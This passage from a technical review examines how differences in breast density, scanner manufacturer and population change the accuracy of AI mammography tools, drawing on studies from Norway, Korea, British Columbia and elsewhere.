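Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, tested how much the look of each manufacturer's images matters. They trained networks to identify breasts above 9.37% density, roughly the densest quarter, using Volpara measurements as labels instead of radiologists' grades. They trained one network on Hologic images, one on GE images and one on an equal mixture of Hologic, GE and Siemens images, using 2,169 women for each network.

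On new images from the same maker, the Hologic network reached an AUC of 0.98 and the GE network 0.97. The Hologic network fell to 0.90 on Siemens images and to 0.56, little better than chance, on GE images. The GE network scored 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two makers. The networks had lost much of their ability to rank women by density, which changing the cut-off could not have fixed because the AUC does not depend on one.

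Chance differences in training do not explain the drop. Hickman and colleagues trained five more networks on separate sets of Hologic images, and all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images. The makers differ in both image processing and detectors (GE's pixels are 100 micrometres wide, and the other two makers' are 70), and the study could not separate their effects. The mixed network generalised best, though it still did worse on GE images than on Siemens ones. All the images date from 2012 to 2015, so the exact figures may not hold for current machines. These networks only graded density, but scanners also affect how well software finds cancer.

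*BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (Pan, Durak and colleagues, August 2026) reports that merging images from several hospitals without aligning them can make a density classifier worse than training on one hospital alone. The same brightness can mean fat on one machine and dense tissue on another, so the network receives contradictory examples. The two datasets named in the title are small, with 447 and 620 patients, but they include expert density grades and let researchers test remedies on the same images.

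Pan and colleagues' remedy is histogram matching, which gives one image the brightness distribution of another. It works in four steps:

1. Ignore the black background, which fills much of a mammogram and would swamp the calculation.
2. Rank the remaining pixels of the image by brightness, and do the same for a reference image from the other hospital.
3. Replace each pixel's value with the value at the same rank in the reference. A pixel brighter than 60% of the breast takes the value that is brighter than 60% of the reference breast.
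4. Blend the result with the original at strengths of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and train on all four versions with the original density grade.

Matching raised the network's AUC from 0.835 to 0.864 on one outside dataset and from 0.817 to 0.861 on another. The same type of network reached 0.965 and 0.983 within those two datasets without matching, so matching closed only part of the gap.

Histogram matching removes some of the information about density, because a dense breast has more bright pixels than a fatty one. This is acceptable in training because each altered image keeps its original grade, which pushes the network to rely on the pattern of the tissue more than on its brightness. But matching all the images from one population to those from another before measuring density could erase the difference between the populations.

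### Image types, racial groups and local readers

Many clinics now take three-dimensional mammograms and use software to compute a flat "synthetic" image from them, which looks different from an ordinary digital mammogram. Matthews, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-site Study of a Breast Density Deep Learning Model*, trained a network on ordinary images from a hospital in the American Midwest, tested it on synthetic images from a clinic in northern California, and then adjusted it with 500 of the clinic's images.

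| | Clinic's radiologists | Network before adjustment | Network after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.3% | 5.7% | 16.9% |
| B | 42.2% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| C | 30.2% | 36.4% | 29.4% |
| D | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.4% |

The adjustment only reweighted the network's four category probabilities. The network's agreement with the radiologists on dense versus non-dense was 92% both before and after. The mismatch was therefore mostly in where the lines between neighbouring categories were drawn, and the Californian radiologists may have been readier to assign category A than those in the Midwest. The adjusted network matches local practice better, but it no longer applies the same standard at both sites.

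Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, tested whether image type and race affected the accuracy of AI density ratings in 23,057 women from hospitals in Atlanta. A network trained only on ordinary images chose the same category as the radiologist for 80.5% of ordinary examinations and 79.4% of synthetic ones. They also trained one network on Black women, one on White women and one on both, and tested all three on Black, White and Asian women. Accuracy was between 80.2% and 83.0% in every combination. None of the three was trained on images of Asian women, and 73% of the Asian women's test examinations were dense, compared with 41% for Black women and 52% for White women.

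This is good evidence that a density classifier can stay accurate despite a large change in density mix when the scanner and the readers stay the same. All the machines were Hologic models, and 13 radiologists had graded more than 90% of the examinations. The radiologists' grades were also the standard of accuracy, so a network that copied them would have scored well even if they had graded one group more strictly than another.

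An earlier test found less uniform results. In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a network listed every density category it could not rule out, so a longer list meant more uncertainty. The lists were longer for Latino or Hispanic women and for one type of scanner. They were also longer at a hospital outside a 33-site trial than within the trial.

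Work since 2024 has done little to settle the matter. Only one of the 26 studies in Robertson and colleagues' review reported its participants' ethnicity. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution* (2026) compared a commercial product's density grades with those of radiologists on 2,182 examinations in Mexico. The correlation for the left breast was only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the product, the scanner, the women and the readers.

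### Comparing two populations

To measure a density shift between two sites, researchers need to use the same software on images from the same model of scanner. Running the same version of Volpara on Siemens images at one site and GE images at the other is not enough, because the scanner also affects the measurement. In Malaysia, Mariapun and colleagues used one program on images from one model of scanner. If the sites have no scanner model in common, researchers need to correct for the difference between scanners.

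Wagner and colleagues propose ranking women by density within each machine. In their data, a woman with a density of 14.5% would be in the densest tenth on the GE machine but not on the Siemens one, where the cut-off is 16.1%. Separate cut-offs select the same share of women on every machine, which is fair if the women are alike. But this method can't show differences between populations, because if each site ranks its own women, exactly 10% will be in the densest tenth at every site, however different the women are.

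Rankings can still help if similar groups of women from a third population have been scanned on each machine. Suppose population X has a median density of 5.8% on GE machines and population Y has a median of 7.9% on Siemens machines. In the Belgian data, 7.9% is the 60th percentile on Siemens, and the 60th percentile on GE is 6.8%. If the two Belgian groups were alike, the machines account for 1.1 points of the 2.1-point difference between X and Y, and the populations account for the other 1.0. The Belgian GE group was small, and the 95% confidence interval for its 60th percentile was 6.4% to 7.3%, so the difference between the populations could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5 points.

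## How a difference in density becomes a distribution shift

A difference in density between two populations can change an AI tool's accuracy even if the tool stays the same. The size of the effect depends on what else differs between the populations. To distinguish the possibilities, let x be the four images of a woman's mammogram, and let y be 1 if she has breast cancer and 0 if she does not. Let d be her density category, s(x) the score the tool gives her mammogram and t the cut-off. P(a | b) means the probability of a among women for whom b is true. Sensitivity is P(s(x) > t | y = 1), and the false positive rate is P(s(x) > t | y = 0).

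### Three kinds of shift

For a developer, a population amounts to a joint probability, P(x, y), which gives how often each mammogram occurs with cancer and without it. Probability theory offers two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

A distribution shift changes at least one of these factors.

- Covariate shift is a change in the images, P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. A clinic may get more dense mammograms, but any particular mammogram still carries the same chance of cancer.
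- Prevalence shift is a change in how common cancer is, P(y), while P(x | y) stays the same. Mammograms with and without cancer look as they did before.
- Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). The same mammogram carries a different chance of cancer in the new population.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common sources of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates them, calling a change in the patients "population shift" and a change in scanner or protocol "acquisition shift". *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography* (Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) makes much the same distinction for mass-detection software and classifies breast density as covariate shift.

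Differences in density do not fit neatly into the textbook definition of covariate shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) restricts the term to problems in which the image determines the label. Castro and colleagues test for this by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. An edit would change a radiologist's opinion but not a biopsy result. When biopsies supply the labels, the tumour causes the white spot on the image, not the reverse. In the causal diagram in *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025), ethnicity and age influence density, which affects how normal tissue looks, how likely cancer is and how hard it is to find.

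A change in the density mix alone still works like a covariate shift. Suppose P(d) changes, but the risk of cancer within each category, P(y | d), stays the same, and so does the appearance of mammograms with and without cancer, P(x | y, d). A mammogram shows its own density, so x fixes d, and Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) = P(x | y, d) × P(y | d) / P(x | d).

The density mix, P(d), does not appear on the right-hand side, so P(y | x) is the same in both populations.

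Cancer rates also differ between populations, in the opposite direction from what density alone would predict. Women with dense breasts get cancer more often, so applying Payne and colleagues' British cancer rates by density category to the American density mixes gives 12.7 cancers per 1,000 women for the White mix and 13.6 for the Asian mix. But when *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models* (Ficorella, Yang and colleagues, 2025) updated a widely used risk calculator with British cancer rates by ethnic group, the average predicted risk was lower in every non-White group than in White women. Moving software from White to East Asian women in Britain would therefore usually bring both denser images and fewer cancers.

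Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, call this combination a mixed shift. They built a method that uses unlabelled images to tell prevalence, covariate and mixed shifts apart, because the right remedy depends on the type of shift. They tested it on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

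If only the prevalence of cancer changes, a tool's sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC stay the same, because they don't depend on the proportion of women who have cancer. However, its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. Suppose a tool correctly gives a mammogram a 10% chance of cancer in a population where 6 women per 1,000 have the disease. Where only 3 per 1,000 have it, the odds for that mammogram halve, and the correct figure is about 5%. Developers who know the new prevalence can make this correction with Bayes' rule.

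Concept shift has no such general remedy. It can arise because density raises the risk of cancer more in one population than in another, or because countries label mammograms differently. Britain waits three years for interval cancers to appear and the Netherlands two, so the same mammogram could count as a missed cancer in Britain and as healthy in the Netherlands. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and note that fixing it may require relabelling some of the data.

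### Adding up the density categories

A tool's overall sensitivity depends on how many of the women with cancer are in each density category and on how well the tool does in each one. The false positive rate works the same way for women without cancer. With Σ for a sum over the categories, the formulas are:

sensitivity = Σ P(d | cancer) × (sensitivity in d)

false positive rate = Σ P(d | no cancer) × (false positive rate in d)

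Both are exact, because every woman belongs to one category and only one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool has a sensitivity of 90% in non-dense breasts (A or B) and 75% in dense ones, with false positive rates of 4% and 8%, respectively. In one population, 35% of women have dense breasts, about the share in the British cohort. In the other, 81% do, about the share in the Korean cohort with a mean age of 43.5. Assume for now that women with and without cancer have the same density mix. Sensitivity in the first population is then 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 85%. The table gives the results for 10,000 women in each population, 60 of whom have cancer.

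| | 35% dense | 81% dense |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Cancers found | 51 | 47 |
| Cancers missed | 9 | 13 |
| False alarms | 537 | 720 |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 8.7% | 6.1% |

The tool is the same in both columns, and so is its accuracy in any one kind of breast.

In reality, women with cancer have denser breasts than women without it, so the two formulas need different weights. *Association of the Interaction Between Mammographic Breast Density, Body Mass Index* (Tran, Moon and colleagues, 2021) followed 7.6 million women in the Korean national screening programme. Before menopause, 82% of the women who later developed breast cancer had dense breasts, compared with 73% of the others. After menopause, the shares were 46% and 30%. With these weights, the example tool would have a sensitivity of 78% and a false positive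 rate of 6.9% before menopause, and 83% and 5.2% after it. Using 30% in both formulas would put sensitivity after menopause at 85.5%, about 2 points too high.

Tran and colleagues excluded women whose cancer was found within 180 days of the screen, so their shares describe cancers that appeared later. The mix among cancers already present at screening could be somewhat different.

### Why the overall AUC is not an average

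The overall AUC is not a weighted average of the AUCs for each density category, because it is calculated from pairs of women, one with cancer and one without, who often have different breast densities. If 35% of women in each group have dense breasts, about 46% of the pairs consist of one woman with dense breasts and one without. The AUC for a single category excludes these mixed pairs, so the overall AUC can be higher or lower than the AUC in every category.

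Suppose a tool gives non-dense breasts a score of 2 without cancer and 5 with it, and dense breasts a score of 6 without cancer and 9 with it. The AUC is 1 within each category, but a woman with cancer in a non-dense breast scores lower than a healthy woman with dense breasts. If 35% of women have dense breasts, this happens in 0.65 × 0.35, or 23%, of all pairs of one woman with cancer and one healthy woman, so the overall AUC is 0.77. If 81% have dense breasts, it happens in only 15% of pairs, and the AUC rises to 0.85. However, a cut-off of 4, which works perfectly for non-dense breasts, would flag every healthy woman with dense breasts, so the false positive rate would rise from 35% to 81%.

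A tool's overall AUC can also be higher than its AUC within each density category. A tool that measured only density would have an AUC of 0.5 in each category, but its overall AUC in the postmenopausal Korean women would be 0.58, because dense breasts were more common among those with cancer.

### Masking, sparse training data and misplaced cut-offs

The lower accuracy in dense breasts that the example assumed is partly due to masking, in which dense tissue hides a tumour. Castro and colleagues treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the anatomy, and a tumour can be present while leaving almost no trace in the image. If a woman with cancer has a mammogram that looks just like those of healthy women, any tool that gives them a low score will give her one too. More training data would not help, and a lower cut-off would catch her cancer only by flagging the healthy women as well. Garrucho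 and colleagues point out that dense tissue can also look like a mass, which adds false alarms. Software may still detect faint signs that radiologists overlook, so it is not necessarily limited to their accuracy. Finding a tumour that the mammogram doesn't reveal takes other information, such as an ultrasound scan or an earlier mammogram.

Masking limits even a perfect model, one whose output for each mammogram is exactly P(y | x). Under a pure covariate shift, P(y | x) does not change, so the model's probabilities remain correct in the new population. This is why Castro and colleagues consider a predictor valid in both populations when only the people differ. However, the model can still miss more cancers in the new population because of masking.

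Suppose that 5% of women, whatever their breast density, have a suspicious mammogram with a 10% chance of cancer, and that the model flags only these women. An unsuspicious mammogram carries a 0.1% chance of cancer if the breast is not dense and 0.4% if it is, because dense tissue hides more tumours. Out of 10,000 women, the model flags 500 and finds 50 cancers, regardless of how many have dense breasts. It misses about 19 cancers if 35% of the women have dense breasts and about 33 if 81% do, so sensitivity falls from 72% to 61%. Every probability is correct in both populations, so checking the probabilities alone would not reveal this drop.

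Training an imperfect model on few dense breasts can make it worse than masking alone would. Castro and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a model's performance on kinds of image missing from its training data. If the training data contain only a few dense breasts, a model too simple to fit every kind of breast will fit the common kind best. Developers can compensate by weighting each training image by P(x) in the target population divided by P(x) in the training data. If 35% of breasts were dense in the training data and 81% in the target population, with nothing else different, each dense image would count 2.3 times (0.81/0.35) and each non-dense image 0.29 times (0.19/0.65). However, weighting adds no new images, so a model trained on five cancers in extremely dense breasts still has only those five to learn from.

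A tool can also fail if its developer set the cut-off in a population with a different mix of breast densities. A developer who wants a false positive rate of 5.4% and sets the cut-off in the population with 35% dense breasts will get 7.2% in the denser population. A higher cut-off would bring the rate back down but would also reduce sensitivity in the denser population, from 78% to about 73% if the scores of each group followed bell curves of equal width.

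Comparing models' AUC within dense breasts helps to tell these faults apart. A misplaced cut-off does not affect this AUC. Sparse training data lower it below what a model trained on more dense breasts can reach on the same images, while masking lowers it for every model.

### Does density carry the same cancer risk everywhere?

The calculations so far assume that the risk of cancer in each density category is the same in every population. If it is not, there may be a concept shift. For a detection tool, differences in risk mainly change the weights in the sensitivity formula, and the effect is fairly small. In the population with 81% dense breasts, the example tool's sensitivity is 77.9% if women with dense breasts get cancer as often as other women, and 76.6% if they get it twice as often. By comparison, going from 35% to 81% dense breasts lowers sensitivity by about 7 points. Differences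 in risk matter more for risk tools, and for any detection tool that has learned to raise the score for density itself.

Women with the densest breasts have about four times the breast cancer risk of women with the fattiest, according to mostly Western data that include Bodewes and colleagues' pooled analysis. In *Development and evaluation of a method to assess breast cancer risk*, the hazard ratios relative to density category B are 0.49 for A and 2.11 for D, so the risk in D is about 4.3 times that in A. *Understanding Susceptibility to Breast Cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which relative risk rose steadily with percent density, from 1.79 at 5–24% to 4.64 above 75%.

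Doubts about whether dense breast patterns raise cancer risk in Chinese women go back to a small study in Singapore. Duffy, Jakes and colleagues (2004), in *Interaction of dense breast patterns with other breast cancer risk factors*, compared 172 women with breast cancer and 338 without. A radiologist who did not know which women had cancer graded the mammograms on the Tabar scale, which has five visual patterns, with IV and V the densest. An earlier analysis of the same study had found that women with pattern IV had 2.59 times the odds of cancer. Among Chinese women, the odds ratio for dense patterns was only 1.23, an increase that could be due to chance. It was 13.99 among the other women, but only three of them with cancer and one without had dense patterns.

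Duffy and colleagues suggested that density in Chinese women might reflect their build more than a disease process, and described the analysis as hypothesis-generating. The 95% confidence interval for the Chinese women, printed as 0.74 to 6.84, is not centred on the estimate as the paper's other intervals are, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

Later studies of Asian women are much larger:

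- Bai, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The association between mammographic density and breast cancer risk in Chinese women*, pooled ten studies from mainland China that included women with and without cancer.
- Mariapun, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Association of area- and volumetric-mammographic density and breast cancer risk*, compared 531 Chinese, Malay and Indian women with cancer in Malaysia and 2,297 without, and measured density by software.
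- Gwak, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Association of Breast Density with Breast Cancer Risk and Stage at Diagnosis*, followed 952,755 Korean women for five years after a screen in 2013 or 2014.

The table sets their results beside those of the Korean study of 7.6 million women.

| | Comparison | Relative risk or odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, mainland China | D against A | 1.24 | 0.42–3.69 |
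| Mariapun and colleagues, Malaysia | Densest quarter against least dense, by area | 2.06 | 1.42–2.99 |
| Tran and colleagues, Korea, before menopause | D against A | 2.36 | 2.24–2.49 |
| Tran and colleagues, Korea, after menopause | D against A | 2.91 | 2.78–3.04 |
| Gwak and colleagues, Korea | D against A | 1.29 | 1.20–1.39 |

The Chinese meta-analysis is only weak evidence that the link between density and cancer is weak. Its interval runs from a large protective effect to almost the Western estimate, and results varied across the ten studies far more than chance would explain. Bai and colleagues also pooled raw counts without adjusting for age. Older women have fattier breasts, so if the women with cancer were older than the women without it, the effect of density would look smaller than it is.

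Bai and colleagues also concluded that density affects cancer risk more before menopause, based on four studies that included only women with cancer. Among these women, the odds of being in density category D rather than A were 42 times as high before menopause as after it. This ratio does not measure how strongly density affects risk, because density falls at menopause in healthy women too. By Tran and colleagues' counts, the ratio was about 21 in Korean women who did not develop cancer and 15 in those who did.

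The two Korean results are harder to reconcile, because both cohorts come from the national screening programme in overlapping years. Gwak and colleagues adjusted for age only in broad bands and had no data on menopause, but the crude odds ratios for category D against A already differ, at 1.21 in their data and about 3.0 in Tran and colleagues'. Only 14% of the cancer-free women in the smaller cohort were in category A, compared with 25% in the larger one, and the age profiles do not seem to explain the difference. The two studies may therefore have selected or linked records differently, in some way that neither paper describes.

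Masking, in which dense tissue hides a cancer on the mammogram, could account for part of the stronger result. Leaving out cancers found soon after the screen removes many that were visible and keeps the hidden ones, which makes density look more dangerous. Masking probably explains only a little of the gap, since Gwak and colleagues got almost the same odds ratios when they left out cancers diagnosed within 90 days.

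The Malaysian study used software to measure density, which avoids disagreement between radiologists, and its odds ratio by volume, 2.21, is close to the one by area. But only 10% of the women with cancer had suitable mammograms, so they may not represent the rest. The odds of cancer rose by a factor of 1.23 for each standard deviation of percent dense area, compared with 1.52 in Australian women. Together, these studies make it likely that density raises the risk of breast cancer in East and Southeast Asian women, but perhaps less steeply than in White women. Inconsistent grading would also make the relationship look less steep, and in Korea a radiologist at each screening centre assigned the density category.

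Evidence on Black women comes mainly from the United States. *Breast Cancer Population Attributable Risk Proportions Associated with Body Mass Index* used data on 1,071,653 women in the American consortium, with 21,253 invasive cancers. It estimates the share of cancers that would have been avoided if every woman in C or D had been in B, assuming that density causes the extra risk. Before menopause, the share was 23.9% in Black women and between 30.4% and 35.0% in the other groups. After menopause, it was between 13.0% and 16.7% in every group. These shares depend on how common dense breasts are and how much they raise the risk. Dense breasts are less common in Black women, so a lower share does not necessarily mean a weaker effect.

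Mahmoud and colleagues' results for BI-RADS density suggest a stronger effect in Black women. After adjustment for BMI, the odds ratios were 2.06 in Black women and 1.55 in White women, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04), according to the abstract on the website of Lunit, which makes mammography AI.

Dense volume, by contrast, predicted cancer about equally well in both groups, and body weight may explain why. Obesity lowers the density category and raises the risk of cancer after menopause. Tran and colleagues found that among postmenopausal Korean women in category A, obese women had 2.64 times the risk of underweight women. The risk in category A is therefore higher in a population with more obesity, even if dense tissue has the same effect everywhere. This shifts P(y | d) but not necessarily P(y | x), because a mammogram also shows breast size.

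Ficorella and colleagues used a public dataset from the American consortium to test whether the effect of density on cancer risk differs between ethnic groups. They found no significant difference in women under 50 (p = 0.12) or in older women (p = 0.053). Their calculator therefore uses the same relative risks for every group, with a separate density distribution and cancer rate for each. The p-value for older women is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a modest difference remains possible.

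## How accuracy falls as density rises

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a detection tool loses in dense breasts by testing it on one population and splitting the results by density. Comparing the tool with radiologists on the same mammograms helps identify the cause. If both lose about the same amount of accuracy, the likely cause is masking, where dense tissue hides tumours, but if the tool loses more, the cause is probably the model or its cut-off.

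### 200,000 examinations in Norway

In *Mammographic density assessment by an artificial intelligence model* (August 2026), Larsen and colleagues ran the commercial tool Transpara 2.1 on 200,000 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. The examinations came from eight centres between 2010 and 2021, half taken on Siemens machines and half on Hologic machines. Radiologists had found 1,235 cancers at screening, and another 368 were interval cancers.

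The AI's AUC was 0.955 in the least dense category and 0.857 in the densest, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*. This means the AI would score a randomly chosen healthy woman higher than a randomly chosen woman with cancer 4.5% of the time in the least dense category and 14.3% of the time in the densest. The interval cancer rate, which reflects the radiologists' original reading, rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000.

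Transpara also measured breast density. According to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026), Larsen and colleagues set the four density categories in advance to contain 15%, 40%, 40% and 5% of examinations. The top category therefore holds a smaller share of examinations than category D does in many other populations, and its roughly 10,000 examinations include only about 31 interval cancers.

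The top density category included 3.3% of the Siemens examinations and 6.7% of the Hologic ones. The machines were in different centres, and women screened on Hologic machines more often lived in cities, so the two groups of women may have differed. In Wagner and colleagues' Belgian data, the Siemens group instead had the larger share in category D. The make of machine does not seem to shift density readings in the same direction everywhere.

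Transpara put the left and right breasts in different density categories in 18.5% of the Norwegian examinations. A programme that grades each woman by her denser breast will put more women in the densest category than one that averages the two. Grading errors also move women into neighbouring categories, which probably makes the fall in AUC look smaller than it is.

When Larsen and colleagues counted only the cancers found at screening, the AUC did not differ significantly between density groups. But radiologists had found all of these cancers, so the comparison leaves out most of the tumours that dense tissue hid.

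The combined AUC may fall largely because interval cancers make up a larger share of cancers in denser breasts. Within one density category, each cancer is compared with the same healthy women, so the AUC for all cancers is the average of the AUCs for screen-detected and interval cancers, weighted by their numbers. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues found in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (2024) that interval cancers made up 10% of all cancers in the least dense breasts and 40% in the densest. With those shares, a hypothetical tool with an AUC of 0.98 for screen-detected cancers and 0.75 for interval cancers at every density would have a combined AUC of 0.96 in the least dense breasts and 0.89 in the densest.

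### Norwegian results at a fixed cut-off

Bergan and colleagues' study used an older version of the same software, Transpara 1.7, on 99,489 examinations of 74,941 women in Stavanger and Bergen. All the images came from GE machines. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the 10.5% that scored 10 counted as flagged. The table uses Volpara's equivalents of categories A to D, and its sensitivities and false positive rates were calculated from the study's counts.

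| Category | Examinations | Cancers | Found by two radiologists | Flagged by AI | AI false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,178 | 90 | 81 (90%) | 71 (79%) | 7.0% |
| B | 49,345 | 450 | 369 (82%) | 358 (80%) | 10.3% |
| C | 23,919 | 280 | 200 (71%) | 227 (81%) | 10.5% |
| D | 6,047 | 63 | 38 (60%) | 48 (76%) | 12.8% |

Overall, the radiologists found 78% of the cancers and the AI flagged 80%. The radiologists did better in fatty breasts and the AI in dense ones. The radiologists' sensitivity fell by 30 points from density category A to D, while the AI's hardly changed. Older Norwegian data on human reading also show lower sensitivity in dense breasts. Imaging Technology News (2018) reported 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations in dense breasts and 1.2 in non-dense ones, which works out to sensitivities of about 71% and 82%.

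The AI was less accurate in denser breasts because it raised more false alarms, 126 per 1,000 examinations in category D compared with 70 in category A. Missed cancers also rose, from 0.9 to 2.5 per 1,000, but mainly because cancer was more common in dense breasts. A stricter cut-off for category D could have held its false positive rate to category A's 7.0%, but sensitivity would have fallen from 76% to about 65%, assuming that scores for examinations with and without cancer followed bell curves of equal width.

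The sensitivities in the table are not directly comparable because the radiologists and the AI had different false positive rates. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus meeting then decides whether to recall the woman, but the AI's flags were not reviewed this way. The readers in Payne and colleagues' British cohort also had a far lower false positive rate than the Norwegian AI had at any density.

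These figures also allow an estimate of what would happen if each density category kept its Norwegian cancer rate, sensitivity and false positive rate, but the population had the density mix of White or Asian women in the American consortium.

| | White mix | Asian mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, two radiologists | 76% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, AI | 80% | 80% |
| AI false positive rate | 10.2% | 10.7% |

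On these assumptions, the change in density mix has a small effect on the software's accuracy. The estimate leaves out all other differences between populations, such as scanners, breast size and the appearance of tumours. It also treats Volpara's grades as equal to radiologists' grades, although the two match only roughly.

Results also varied between hospitals. The software flagged 94.8% of the cancers found at screening in Stavanger and 85.6% of those in Bergen, although both used GE machines. That gap is nearly as large as the one between density categories A (84.0%) and D (94.7%).

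### Whether the software really saw the interval cancers

In category D, the AI flagged 12 of the 25 interval cancers, and it missed two of the 38 cancers that radiologists had found. A flag on an earlier mammogram does not prove that the tumour was visible, because the software may have flagged something else in the image. Given the false positive rate in category D, the AI would have flagged about three of the 25 by chance even if none had been visible.

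DenseBreast-info reports that 33% to 41% of the interval cancers in the 2026 Norwegian study had the top AI score. Its conclusion that AI could reduce interval cancers by at least that share is too optimistic, because some of those cancers got the top score by chance, and a radiologist who saw the score might still have decided not to recall the woman.

Reviewing individual cases helps to separate hidden tumours from overlooked ones. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms of 46 interval cancers. They judged 19 to be true negatives, meaning that the screen showed no sign of cancer. The AI gave 17 of the 46 cancers a score of 10, and 19 a score of 7 or lower. Radiologists rated 12 of those 19 low-scoring cases as true negatives, so most of them had no visible sign for the AI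 to detect. The other seven had at least a minimal sign, but the AI scored them as low risk.

In the same review, the AI gave the top score to 13 of 30 examinations in category B and 3 of 11 in category C. These samples are too small to show a trend, and only one woman was in category D.

### British Columbia

Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection*, tested a commercial system on 136,700 women who had screening mammograms in British Columbia in 2019 and early 2020. Counting cancers diagnosed within a year, the AUC was 0.96 for women whose breast density radiologists had graded as category A, 0.94 for B, 0.93 for C and 0.84 for D. The AUC for category D was significantly lower than for each of the others.

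Accuracy fell little until category D, the densest, where it dropped by 9 points. If other systems behave the same way, the share of women in category D matters more than the share with dense breasts. In the American consortium, category D is four times as common among Asian women as among Black women, while dense breasts are less than twice as common. Swedish researchers also found that all three commercial systems they tested did worst in category D.

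The 95% confidence interval for the AUC in category D runs from 0.76 to 0.91. If the AUC in category C is close to its estimate, the true drop from C to D could be as small as 2 points or as large as 17. An interval this wide implies only about 40 cancers in category D, by a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC.

Graham-Knight and colleagues compared the AI system with radiologists across all breast densities combined. For cancers found within one year of the screen, sensitivity was 92.6% for radiologists and 89.4% for the AI. Within two years, it was 83.5% and 84.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists' sensitivity fell more because most cancers found in the second year were in women they had cleared. A short follow-up favours radiologists because their recalls determine which cancers are found early. This bias probably also makes radiologists look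 better in dense breasts than they are, since more of the cancers there are found late.

A much smaller test, reported in *A Density-Informed Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Improving Breast Cancer Detection* (2025), found a steeper fall. The framework combines mammograms with thermal images, but the mammography AI on its own found 26 of 27 cancers in non-dense breasts and 19 of 28 in dense ones, while its false positive rate rose from 10% to 17%. Because it both missed more cancers and raised more false alarms in dense breasts, changing the cut-off could not have removed the whole loss. But one in six of the 324 women had cancer, far more than in any screening programme, and the paper reports no results for radiologists reading the same mammograms.

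### A Korean cohort with mostly dense breasts

The Norwegian and Canadian women were mostly in their fifties and sixties. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* covers 89,855 Korean women with a mean age of 43.5 who had their first digital mammogram at one hospital's screening centres between 2009 and 2020. Radiologists graded 87.1% of them as having dense breasts, and the AI graded 80.8% as dense. The difference was much larger for category D, where radiologists placed 41.6% of the women and the AI placed 18.5%.

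The researchers ran Lunit's detection software on the stored images and counted a score of 10% or more as a flag. One of six radiologists had read each mammogram during routine care. The cancer registry recorded 143 breast cancers within 12 months of the screen. In the table, specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist or the software does not flag, or 100% minus the false positive rate. The recall rate is the share of all women whom the radiologist or the software flags. The radiologists' figures come before the slash and the AI's after it.

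| Density graded by | Category | Cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | A or B | 18 | 77.8% / 77.8% | 86.5% / 96.1% | 13.6% / 4.0% |
| Radiologists | C | 66 | 75.8% / 63.6% | 77.9% / 93.6% | 22.2% / 6.5% |
| Radiologists | D | 59 | 61.0% / 67.8% | 74.5% / 91.5% | 25.5% / 8.6% |
| AI | A or B | 24 | 83.3% / 75.0% | 78.8% / 96.3% | 21.3% / 3.8% |
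| AI | C | 91 | 69.2% / 62.6% | 77.1% / 93.2% | 23.0% / 6.9% |
| AI | D | 28 | 60.7% / 75.0% | 78.3% / 89.2% | 21.8% / 10.9% |

The AI's sensitivity was 78% in breasts that radiologists graded as non-dense and 66% in those they graded as dense. The radiologists' sensitivity fell from 78% to 69%. The similar declines suggest masking by dense tissue, but only 18 of the cohort's cancers were in non-dense breasts, too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity there (the confidence interval runs from 52% to 94%).

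False alarms rose more clearly with density than missed cancers did. The AI's false positive rate was 3.9% in non-dense breasts and 8.5% in category D, or about 46 more false alarms per 1,000 women. The AI missed 0.3 cancers per 1,000 women in non-dense breasts and 0.5 in category D.

The AI seems to have done worse than the radiologists only in category C, where it found 42 of the 66 cancers and they found 50, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). However, the radiologists flagged more than three times as many women. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AI's sensitivity in C would have risen from 64% to about 86% with a cut-off low enough to match the radiologists' number of false alarms. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a completely hidden tumour scores no higher than healthy tissue. Still, a strict cut-off seems a more likely explanation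 for the AI's shortfall in category C than an inability to read dense breasts.

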